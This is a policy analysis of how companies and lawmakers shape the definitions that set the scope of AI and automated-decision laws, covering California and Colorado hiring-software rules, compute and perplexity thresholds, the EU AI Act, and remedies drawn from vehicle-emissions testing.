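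Perplexity reflects improvements in training methods that a count of training operations leaves out. OpenAI published results for thirteen models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A regulator who looked only at compute could miss a change like this if it came from better methods.

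But the measure applies only to pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The figures in Kaplan's article, as oaoage reports them, show the same problem within a single company.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
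|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored twelve points higher. Kaplan therefore objects that such a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game, because a developer can raise or lower it through choices about how to train or test the model. For example, suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 910. That is 0.70 per token if the passage is split into 1,300 short tokens, but 0.91 if it is split into 1,000 longer ones. A developer that wanted to stay above a limit of 0.70 could use longer tokens and report a higher loss for equally good predictions. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models already use many more tokens per word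 than OpenAI's, so the same limit would treat the two companies differently. Regulators could measure loss per character instead, but they would still have to agree on the text to use. Each company currently tests on its own code, so according to Kaplan outsiders can compare only the rates of improvement.

Perplexity limits would be voluntary for now, and no law uses them. Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Unlike with compute, a developer can't calculate any of these before training starts, so regulators wouldn't know whether a rule covered a model until it existed.

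## Do companies change the definition instead of the product?

Companies and their trade associations press lawmakers to change definitions, and the laws of California and Colorado have both moved towards what business asked for. California's privacy agency narrowed its definition of ADMT until, by its own estimate, it covered a tenth of the businesses subject to the state's privacy law, while Colorado's legislature kept a broad definition but removed many of the duties attached to it. Lobbying is only one possible cause, because governors and the federal government pushed in the same direction, and real faults in the early drafts also gave lawmakers reason to cut them back.

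### California's three definitions

In 2020 California voters passed Proposition 24, which created the CPPA and told it to write rules letting people opt out of ADMT and get information about how businesses used it. The measure doesn't define ADMT, so the agency had to. The table applies each version of its definition to the hiring tool's ranking.

| Version | What the software has to do | Does it cover a ranking that a recruiter reads? | Agency's estimate of businesses covered |
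|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 draft | Make or carry out a decision, or "facilitate" a person's decision | Yes | No estimate |
| November 2024 proposal | Replace a person's decision or "substantially facilitate" it | Yes, if the ranking is a key factor | 13,082 to 52,326 |
| May 2025 revision, final that September | Replace or "substantially replace" a person's decision | Only where the recruiter's part doesn't count as human involvement | 5,233 |

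#### "Facilitate"

The CPPA announced its first draft on 27 November 2023 in *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (2023). The draft, *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023), covered software that used computation "as whole or part of a system" to make a decision or help a person make one. IAPP's *CPPA's draft automated decision-making rules unpacked* compared this definition with the broadest category in Colorado's existing privacy regulations, which covers processing with a person involved.

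The definition was broad, but the opt-out applied only to listed uses. These included decisions about jobs, loans and housing; profiling workers, students and job applicants, for example with keystroke loggers; and profiling people in public places such as shops and parks. The draft let a business refuse an opt-out if it had no reasonable alternative. The draft's example was a service that had to screen thousands of CVs within hours to fill a job that day.

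#### "Substantially facilitate"

The formal proposal followed on 22 November 2024. According to National Law Review, software used in a person's decision was now covered only if it was a "key factor", as when an employer uses a score as the primary factor. The proposal also excluded ordinary tools such as spreadsheets, unless they carried out, replaced or substantially facilitated a decision.

Opposition grew during the comment period, which ended on 19 February 2025. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the draft went beyond the agency's legal authority and intruded on the work of the legislature and the governor. A group of legislators made a similar complaint in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (California Legislature, 2025), pointing to the many AI bills they had considered in 2024. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, says TechNet, a trade group whose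 members include Google and Amazon, also opposed the draft.

On 4 April 2025 the agency's board told its staff to narrow the rules. Later that month Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board, warning that the regulations "could create significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*.

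#### "Substantially replace"

The board approved a much narrower text for comment on 1 May. Its chair, Jennifer Urban, described the ADMT rules as "cut to the bone", according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The new definition covered only decisions made without human involvement. The agency removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions. It also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence, the ADMT duties for profiling workers and people in public places, and the required notice to people who had received an adverse decision. Employers still have to assess the risks of some workplace monitoring.

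In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the CPPA said it wanted to focus on a "higher-risk use" of the technology, match other jurisdictions' laws more closely, and "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It said public comments had prompted the change and that it might revisit the definition. It did not say that the broader version had been unlawful.

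#### How many businesses each version covered

The CPPA had no data on how many businesses used ADMT, so its *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2024) calculated what would happen if 25%, 50% or all of the businesses covered by the privacy law used the technology in a regulated way. It put the number of covered California businesses at 52,326. The agency acknowledged that this was probably too high, because it had assumed that every small firm in certain industries handled large amounts of personal data. Leaving out firms with fewer than five employees would have cut the number of these small firms from about 27,000 to about 5,500. CMC (2024), a critique published by CalChamber, objected that the total was too low because it left out tens of thousands of companies in other states that sell to Californians.

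The agency assumed, based on its own "knowledge and expertise", that the final definition would cover 10% of the 52,326 businesses. The drop from at least 13,082 covered businesses to 5,233 therefore shows how much the agency believed it had narrowed the rules, but nobody counted the businesses before or after.

The agency also halved its estimate of the ten-year cost of the whole package, from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the new total and the ADMT rules for 9%, or $448 million, which is about $8,600 a year for each covered business. Part of the reduction came from correcting an assumption about how much audit work companies already do, but the agency also expected the cost of the ADMT rules to fall by 83%, according to National Law Review.

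#### What the agency refused to change

Businesses asked the CPPA to narrow its rules further in the second round of comments, which *FSOR Appendix B* summarises. Some wanted the agency to regulate only fully automated systems. Others wanted it to exclude the search software that recruiters use, or to exempt calculators even when a company based a decision solely on one. The agency refused all three requests because Proposition 24 didn't limit it to "solely" automated decisions, and because it said unconditional exemptions would help businesses get around the rules.

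The agency made one change at this stage. Commenters worried that the phrase "ADMT includes profiling" might cover profiling that wasn't used to make decisions, and suggested limiting it to profiling that "replaces or substantially replaces" human decision-making. The agency wrote that it disagreed, but it added nearly the same wording.

Advocates had no more success than businesses in this round. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and its allies objected in their *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment* that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage" by deciding that its tool only assisted a person. Other commenters said that employers had done this under New York City's hiring law. The agency answered that a business that misclassified its tool would be breaking the law. That is true, but it doesn't address detection, since outsiders in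 New York couldn't tell which employers had misclassified their tools.

Another commenter asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency said its text already required this, because analysing the software's output "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". The regulations don't contain those words, but a regulator could cite the reply against an employer whose recruiter spends 47 seconds on each file.

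### Colorado's broad definition with fewer duties

Colorado's 2024 act applied to AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning that their output helped make the decision and could change the outcome. Before Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024, businesses called its requirements unworkable, especially for small companies. The state's union federation, the AFL-CIO, also opposed the bill, and Fortune (2024) reported that unions feared it relied too much on companies reporting on themselves.

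The act never took effect. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that singled out the Colorado act and called for a task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026, xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing the act. The federal government asked to join the case, the first time it had done so in a challenge to a state AI law, according to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, an analysis by Levi and Ghaemmaghami of the law firm Skadden. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act while the court considered xAI's request and the legislature considered changes. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

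The new law dropped the requirements for impact assessments and risk management policies, along with the duty to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. The definition changed much less. An output must now actually affect the decision, while under the 2024 act it only had to be capable of doing so, but the software no longer has to be AI. The list of consequential decisions is nearly the same.

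Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the legislature kept the term "AI" out of the definition so that nobody could call the statute an AI law. If they are right, Colorado responded to the federal order much as a company might respond to a statute, by describing its law in terms the order didn't target.

#### The dispute over the rules

The argument then moved to the attorney general's rules on "material influence". In October Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, proposed replacing the presumption that a score had influenced any decision that agreed with it. The department would instead consider whether the reviewer had authority, understood the subject and examined other information, and whether that information played a "significantly larger role" than the software.

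An employer could still use a genuine human review of the score to rebut the presumption, and would have a new reason to keep records of that review. Crenshaw therefore overstated the problem in arguing that the presumption removed the incentive to have a person review the score.

The Chamber also wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, and criticised the department for not estimating the cost to businesses. California's agency, by contrast, had published estimates that its critics could dispute. The Chamber asked for disclosure to be limited to the categories of data behind a score, since competitors or fraudsters might use the score itself to work out how a model operates.

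EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay argued for stronger rules. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified at the hearing on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

The department dropped the agreement condition from the rules it adopted in November, which gave the Chamber part of what it had requested. As a result, the presumption now applies even if the recruiter decided against the score, which the Chamber can't have wanted.

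### Workday's "controlling factor"

Workday, which Derek Mobley is suing over its hiring software, has promoted its own definition. In early 2024 reporters obtained a Workday draft bill marked confidential. According to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, the bill would regulate a tool only if a company had "specifically developed and marketed" it, or modified it, to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision.

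This wording would probably exclude the hiring tool. Its vendor could market the ranking as an aid to recruiters. The tool would then fall outside the law even if a recruiter simply invited the top ten candidates. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told The Record that the phrase "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". Workday replied that the law should distinguish AI that controls a decision from AI that informs a person who remains accountable for it.

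The Record found the phrase, with slight variations, in bills introduced in six states in January and February 2024: California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. The evidence that Workday influenced the bills varies by state:

- Connecticut state senator James Maroney said Workday had sent him its model bill and he had considered its ideas.
- Clyde Shavers, a representative in Washington state, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies.
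- In California, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release quoted a Workday executive who was "pleased to have contributed".
- Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island.

The wording could have reached Illinois and Rhode Island through a working group of lawmakers from several states that Maroney led. A Workday executive presented the company's proposals to the group in March 2024.

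*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) examined how far Workday's draft had spread by comparing it with 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. It counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten of the draft's sentences closely matched the bill's text, and found three such bills from 2023, five from 2024 and one from early 2025. This largely confirmed The Record's list, although the Connecticut bill fell below the threshold and the comparison added one from Oklahoma. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes Workday's approach, co-produced the study, but anyone can check the matching method.

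Text similarity can't show who copied whom. Pham and colleagues ran the same test on a model bill from a civil rights group, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and found twelve close matches. Four of the matching bills were introduced in 2023, but the group didn't publish its model until December of that year. Some of the shared language therefore probably came from the bills, or from an older text that both used. The same could be true of Workday's three matches from 2023. The comparison also shows that companies aren't the only ones that supply lawmakers with definitions.

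None of the six bills became law. Fortune reported that Workday endorsed Bauer-Kahan's bill in California after legislators removed a provision that would have let people sue. Pluribus News later reported that the company had downgraded its position to "support if amended" because of further changes. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the decline of Workday's text in 2025. In April 2026, the Communications Workers of America's guide *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* still listed the "Workday Bills" as bad legislation.

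### The case for narrower wording

Businesses had good reasons to object to the early drafts. The word "facilitate" covers any software that helps a person decide, including a spreadsheet that adds up test scores. Commenters told the California agency that even its revised definition could reach inventory systems, safety tracking and software that calculates routine bonuses. Under all three versions, most duties applied only when a business used the tool for a listed purpose, which answers much of the objection. But every business would still have had to check its ordinary software against the list.

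Members of the agency's board also found problems. MultiState's *California Agency Retreats on Bold AI Regulation Plans* describes a concern that the rules on assigning work could cover choosing a delivery driver because the driver was nearby. Another provision, on people in sensitive places such as hospitals, might have required a company to do a risk assessment before delivering a pizza to a nurse at work.

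Small firms also worried about cost. One comment in the CPPA's files predicted that small operations would need to hire legal and compliance staff. The agency first estimated that the package would cost a small business $7,045 to $92,896 initially and $19,317 a year afterwards. After the revisions, the estimates were $6,058 to $36,950 initially and $15,831 a year afterwards.

These estimates support the complaint that small firms can't afford audits, but not the argument for narrowing the definition of ADMT. The main expense is the yearly cybersecurity audit, which Proposition 24 requires regardless of how the agency defines ADMT. The agency reduced that burden by giving businesses with under $50 million in revenue until April 2030 to complete their first audit.

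Companies that sell in many states also have a legitimate interest in consistent wording. Shavers told The Record that legislators should work together to avoid conflicting laws that companies would struggle to follow. But any widely shared definition may also reflect the preferences of whoever drafted it.

### How much of the change lobbying explains

Lobbying probably explains more of California's change in 2025 than its change in 2024. Adding "substantially" in 2024 excluded software with a minor role from the definition, which a careful drafter might have done after rereading the first text. The spreadsheet problem can't explain the 2025 move to "replace", because the 2024 proposal already excluded spreadsheets unless they played a large part in a decision. The agency fixed its other problem cases without changing the definition of ADMT, by limiting the rule on assigning work to employees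 and adding an exception for delivering goods to people in sensitive places.

Legal doubt is a weaker explanation, at least according to the agency's official position that both the proposed and the revised definitions were within its authority. But board member Alastair Mactaggart, who had sponsored Proposition 24, feared that companies would overwhelm the small agency with lawsuits or persuade Congress to override California's privacy law. Some changes to the risk assessments also seem designed to avoid free speech claims.

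The agency also had to finish within a year of the November 2024 proposal or start again. Board members said in May 2025 that they wanted to complete a set of rules and build on it later. Opponents who could threaten delay therefore had influence even when their arguments were weak.

Newsom's letter can't have caused the board's decision of 4 April, because it praised that decision, but it also mentioned that the governor's office had been raising its concerns with agency staff for a year. EPIC's *Californians Deserve Better Than Newsom's DOGE, But Better* attributes the retreat to lobbying by the technology industry. Freshfields, a law firm that welcomed the changes, attributes it to concerns from industry groups, the legislature and the governor. A critic and a supporter of the changes therefore agree that outside pressure mattered, although neither can separate the direct influence of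 business from its influence through elected officials. Consumer Watchdog adds that the agency lost its first director and its most privacy-focused board member around the same time, but doesn't show that industry caused either departure.

Federal pressure was more important in Colorado. Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the 2026 replacement statute was probably a response to complaints from the federal government and industry. The Trump administration objected mainly to the duties on discrimination, which the legislature removed. If companies mostly wanted to escape the definition, they got little from the new statute, which is probably why the Chamber fought so hard over the rules.

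Economics also affects who lobbies. If the 83% fall in ADMT costs applied over the full ten years, California's narrower definition would save businesses about $2.2 billion. A vendor that gets a definition changed shares the benefit with every competitor, whereas it would keep the benefit of redesigning its own product. Most companies therefore have reason to leave lobbying to trade associations, though a vendor as large as Workday may gain enough to lobby by itself.

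Companies can influence a definition most cheaply by lobbying before lawmakers settle it, but they can't sensibly design products around it until afterwards. Neither California's nor Colorado's ADMT rules have taken effect, so the lobbying of the past three years doesn't show that companies prefer it to changing their products. A narrow definition in one state can also help companies argue for one elsewhere, as the trade association CCIA did when it cited California's threshold to Colorado.

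## Can a definition be written so that avoiding it does not pay?

Lawmakers can make avoidance less profitable, but no wording removes the incentive entirely. A definition is hardest to avoid when a firm can escape it only by changing how the product affects people, and when someone checks whether the firm has made that change. The best evidence comes from cars. New European diesels became much cleaner after the EU began testing them on the road. Comparable rules for AI are still drafts or have not taken effect.

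### Defining the effect instead of the technique

If a law never mentions how software works, a firm can't escape it by swapping a trained model for a formula. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argues that lawmakers shouldn't use the term "AI" to set a law's scope. Schuett derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and American legal principles. The definition should cover everything that needs regulating and nothing that doesn't, and it should be precise, understandable, easy to apply and flexible enough to survive technical change. Schuett judges that existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the flexibility requirement.

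Schuett would instead define scope by what causes the risk, which can be a technical approach, an application or a capability. None of these alone meets all six requirements, so Schuett recommends combining them. One example is a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (training on labelled examples).

Schuett's example definition is precise but would be easy to avoid, and resistance to avoidance isn't among the six requirements. A developer could train a similar system without labels, and the law would not cover it. Each added element narrows the definition and gives firms another way to avoid it. Schuett also suggests a definition of automated decision-making that excludes systems that only make recommendations. The hiring tool's vendor could qualify for that exclusion by having a recruiter click "approve".

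In the closing chapter of the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Garcia argues that some laws prompted by AI needn't mention it. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception all existed before AI, and a law can target them directly. Garcia also warns that technical categories become outdated. Early US telecommunications law assumed voice calls, which made data networks hard to classify when they appeared.

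American employment discrimination law already gives developers little to gain from relabelling their software. In the preliminary rulings in the Workday case, relabelling hasn't taken the software outside that law.

The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches, with an inference test based on technique and a list of high-risk uses based on purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines on that list confirm that human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Developers can still avoid the inference test more easily than the list.

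Definitions based on effect cover a lot of ordinary software. AFME, a trade association for European financial markets, complained that the draft guidelines discuss a grade calculator as if it needed an exemption, even though it only computes a weighted average. Supporters of broad definitions would reply that such an average can still keep a student out of university.

A ban on harm is also enforced late, because a rejected applicant first has to suspect discrimination, find evidence and sue. If lawmakers want employers to warn applicants beforehand, they have to define which tools require a warning.

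### Duties that rise gradually

Firms gain less from making small changes to avoid a law's duties when those duties phase in gradually (a slope) than when they all begin at a threshold (a notch). Suppose a law imposes duties costing $1 million on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer planning a run 1% above the threshold would save the whole $1 million by cutting the run by 1%. If the cost of the duties instead rose steadily from zero at 0.5 × 10^26 operations to $1 million at 1.5 × 10^26, the same cut would save about $10,000, and the developer would have to roughly halve the run to avoid the duties.

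The EU has tried a limited version of this. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which enacted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, extends several concessions for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 staff and, broadly, no more than €150 million in annual turnover. According to the preamble, firms that outgrow the small category should not suddenly face the rules for large ones.

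A large firm that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. As one concession, the limit for a smaller firm is the lower of the two amounts. The table shows the effect on firms with fewer than 250 staff, classified by turnover alone.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine before the change | Maximum fine after the change |
|---|---|---|
| €49 million | €1.47 million | €1.47 million |
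| €51 million | €15 million | €1.53 million |
| €149 million | €15 million | €4.47 million |
| €151 million | €15 million | €15 million |

The amendment removed a jump of about €13.5 million at €50 million in turnover and created one of about €10.5 million at €150 million. Fewer firms are near the new threshold, but those that are still have an incentive to stay below it.

Under the same regulation, the high-risk duties for hiring tools start on 2 December 2027, and they apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. The hiring tool's vendor could therefore avoid the duties by launching in Berlin in November 2027 and making no major redesigns. Applicants would be left with an old model, because improving it could make the whole product subject to them.

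Gradual rules can still reward avoidance. Fuel-economy targets that loosened steadily as a car's footprint grew gave carmakers no threshold to aim for, but still rewarded them for every extra square foot. Many legal duties also can't be scaled gradually, since an employer either tells an applicant about a score or doesn't. Lawmakers could instead split one large threshold into three smaller ones by requiring a notice for any score, an explanation when the score counts for at least a third of the decision, and a human appeal when the score alone determines the outcome. Regulators would then have to measure how much a score counts, and employers could still regroup their criteria to change the result, as they can under New York City's rule.

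### Making the firm prove its exemption

Under most definitions, a firm decides privately that a law doesn't cover it, and a regulator has to discover that decision before disputing it. Lawmakers can instead presume that the law applies, as Colorado does for scores that an employer has reviewed. They can also require the firm to record its reasons or register its claim that it isn't covered.

The AI Act does both for vendors that consider a listed system exempt. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the registration duty survived the Digital Omnibus after the EU's data protection bodies objected to dropping it. The final regulation shortened the entry, however, by deleting a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system is available. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces both items from the original text.

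A vendor must still register the system's intended purpose and which of the Act's four exemption conditions it relies on. It must also write an assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask for it. A journalist or a rejected applicant will be able to see that a vendor claims its tool performs only "a narrow procedural task", but not the vendor's reasons. These requirements are therefore more useful to regulators than to the public, although the public did most of the checking in New York.

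New York City's agency had no list of the employers that had decided the law didn't apply to them. If employers had been required to register that decision and give a reason, the 23 that told Consumer Reports they were outside the law would have been on record. An employer that used a scoring tool but appeared on neither list would have been breaking the law however it interpreted the definition.

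The evidence from cars on disclosure rules is mixed. American rules didn't stop Volkswagen from concealing its software, but regulators could treat the concealment as a violation however "defeat device" was interpreted. In Europe, disclosure didn't stop the authorities from approving cars with thermal windows. The EU's AI register has no results yet because the classification rules behind it don't yet apply.

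Firms object that a company whose software merely reformats CVs has to document and register a product that poses little risk, while a dishonest company may simply not register. The legislature therefore cut the two items to make the duty more proportionate. But there was a strong case for keeping the summary of grounds, since the vendor has to write a longer version anyway.

### Treating trivial workarounds as covered

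Under patent law's doctrine of equivalents, a copy of an invention with a token change can infringe the patent even if it falls outside the literal wording. Under the usual American test, a product infringes in this way if it does substantially the same thing, in substantially the same way, to get the same result. Burk, who defends some avoidance as useful, suggests that regulators borrow the idea to separate real alternatives from trivial ones.

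A tax authority with this power could have taxed a 17.9-inch arrow shaft as if it were 18 inches long. The hiring tool is a harder case. A point formula that managers wrote from scratch would probably count as a real alternative, because it does the same job in a different way. A formula that the vendor fitted to reproduce the old model's rankings would look much more like an equivalent.

The Commission's draft guidelines would apply similar reasoning to the AI Act. They address three of the workarounds that researchers had predicted:

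- Disclaimers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would not let a provider escape by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them.
- General-purpose labels. A system that its provider presents as broadly useful would count as high-risk if the provider doesn't consistently exclude such uses, especially where they are foreseeable. An education company couldn't avoid the duties just by calling its marking tool a general assistant.
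- Split products. If several AI systems together influence a decision about someone, regulators would assess them as one, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. According to Freshfields, only separable parts that do purely procedural or preparatory work could stay outside.

On this reading, a vendor gains nothing by splitting its tool into one model that reads CVs and another that ranks the results. It's less clear what happens if the model's output feeds a fixed formula, because the guidelines discuss combinations of AI systems. It's also unclear whether the guidelines apply to a vendor that uses a model once to produce a table of scores for universities and then sells only the table.

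The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The conflicting European and English rulings on thermal windows show how much this remedy depends on the judge.

The EU has since given providers more say over one definition. A component of a machine or a medical device can be high-risk if it performs a safety function. The July regulation's preamble bases that function on the provider's intended purpose, and excludes systems meant only for tasks such as performance optimisation. Paul Weiss notes that, under the draft guidelines, calling a component a "performance optimiser" still wouldn't keep it outside the definition if a realistic failure would endanger people. The two texts are compatible, but providers will naturally stress the preamble, which is more lenient.

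The main objection to an equivalents rule is uncertainty. Schuett quotes the EU court's principle that rules should let people "know precisely the extent of the obligations which are imposed on them". A company that sold 17.9-inch shafts wouldn't know whether it owed the tax, or whether 17 inches would have been safe. Honest firms would pay lawyers to find out, and some would abandon useful alternatives. American patent law limits this problem by generally stopping patent owners from reclaiming what they gave up to get the patent. A regulator could accept a similar limit. California's privacy agency deliberately deleted "facilitate" from its definition, so under that limit it could hardly argue later that software that facilitates a decision is equivalent to software that replaces one.

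### Testing products in use

The gap between laboratory tests and real driving grew because carmakers knew exactly how officials would test a car. The EU therefore required new models to pass a test on public roads as well from September 2017, and extended this to all new cars from September 2019. A technician fits a portable analyser to the exhaust and drives for 90 minutes to two hours through towns, on rural roads and on motorways. Traffic and route vary, so a car can't recognise a fixed sequence of speeds.

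Before this change, a stricter laboratory limit had not been enough. The EU cut the limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars from 180 to 80 milligrams per kilometre. Germany's environment agency estimated in 2017 that cars built to the older limit emitted 906 milligrams per kilometre on the road, about five times that limit, and cars built to the newer one emitted 507, more than six times the new limit.

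The road test initially allowed 168 milligrams, more than twice the laboratory limit, and later about 115. A car that barely passed at 168 would emit about a third as much as the earlier cars. On-road measurements of models approved under the new rules have generally found emissions far below the earlier average, and often below 80 milligrams.

The road test probably wasn't the only reason diesel emissions fell. The Volkswagen scandal, the lawsuits and the threat of city bans on diesels also pushed makers to cut emissions, and better exhaust treatment was already spreading. The test also excludes extreme temperatures, high mountain roads and very hard acceleration, so a maker could still design for only the conditions it covers.

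#### Plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids are a case where road tests fail. They have a battery that owners can charge from the mains and an engine that takes over when the battery runs down. The official carbon dioxide figure depends on an assumption about what share of their driving owners do on battery power. Since 2021, new cars have carried meters that record actual fuel use, and the European Commission published the first results in 2024. Ordinary petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures, while plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figures.

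Owners charged their cars less often than the formula assumed, and engines ran more than expected even when the battery had charge, so the carmaker didn't need to cheat in any test. A road test of one car can't show how often thousands of owners plug in. The EU has since changed the formula, cutting the assumed share of electric driving from about 80% to about half for a car with an electric range of 60 kilometres.

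A vendor can sell a hiring tool with a good review screen that recruiters rarely use, just as a carmaker can fit a charging socket that drivers rarely use. An inspection would show that recruiters can open every application, while the records might show that hardly any do. New York's audits have a similar weakness, since some auditors tested tools with randomly generated scores.

To measure use, regulators would need something like the fuel meters, such as logs of how many files each employer opened and how often its recruiters departed from the ranking. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. But that duty applies only to systems inside the definition, so regulators can't use the logs to catch a vendor that has wrongly classified its system as outside it. The road test could cover every new car because lawmakers could easily define a car. Recruiters could also game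 the logs, and the logs would give regulators detailed records of individual workers.

### Adopting one definition everywhere

If every jurisdiction used the same definition, firms would have no reason to build local versions and would spend less on lawyers. In the United States, supporters of this idea mostly want Congress to pre-empt state laws, or override them with a federal law.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute. President Trump's December 2025 order instead created a task force to sue states, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous, and told officials to draft a bill for a single national framework.

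Congress hasn't passed such a definition. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late September, Congress was unlikely to act on AI's main risks before the midterm elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

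The Democrats' victory in November has changed what a federal law might contain. Any bill must still survive a possible veto from a president who favours light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono hopes this will produce a modest law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

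A federal law that pre-empts state AI laws needs a definition too. The June draft covers state laws "related to AI development", according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That phrase describes California's law on the largest models more naturally than Colorado's duties on employers that only use a scoring tool, so states and companies would probably dispute the meaning of "development".

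In a law that bans regulation, a broad definition exempts more software. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Cavello and colleagues trace the ban's definition to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, whose sponsors wanted to regulate as much decision-making software as possible. In the ban, the same definition would have stopped states from regulating that software.

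#### One definition, one loophole

When laws share a definition, a firm can avoid all of them with one redesign. In the example with three markets, one redesign took the product outside the rules in both A and B, for an expected cost of 7. If B's definition were different enough to need a second redesign at the same price, avoiding both would cost 12. Complying with local versions costs 11, so the firm would do better to comply. The hiring tool's vendor is already in a similar position, because no single change takes the tool outside all five laws that could cover it.

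Laws can also use the same wording without having the same meaning, as the defeat-device rulings show. But Sun and colleagues credit the wide copying of the OECD's definition with some international harmony, despite the definition's ambiguities.

Differing laws also let states learn from each other, an argument American lawyers usually trace to Justice Louis Brandeis, who in 1932 described a state as a possible laboratory for policy. There are signs of this in AI law. Commenters in California cited New York City's experience to argue, unsuccessfully, against a narrow definition. Connecticut based its new law partly on New York's but widened the definition.

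Differing state definitions are harder on small companies. A company the size of Workday can afford a lawyer for every state, while a start-up may sell in only a few states or ignore the rules. Each new definition has its own limits, so developers get more ways to avoid regulation as well as more obstacles. Firms that face many conflicting laws also have a good argument for replacing them all with a single weak one.

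A shared definition is easier to defend if someone can amend it quickly. Under the AI Act, the European Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. It can add to the list and change the exemption conditions without new legislation, though Parliament or the Council can veto the changes. One correction would close a loophole in 27 countries, whereas American states would have to amend their laws one at a time. The Commission can also remove uses from the list, so companies would have one body to lobby instead of many.

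States can learn from each other only if they collect comparable evidence. New York City never counted the employers its law covered, so Connecticut's legislators could see that few employers had published audits but not how much the definition contributed to that. Colorado's attorney general will have to report enforcement actions from 2028, but not how many firms decided that the law didn't apply to them.
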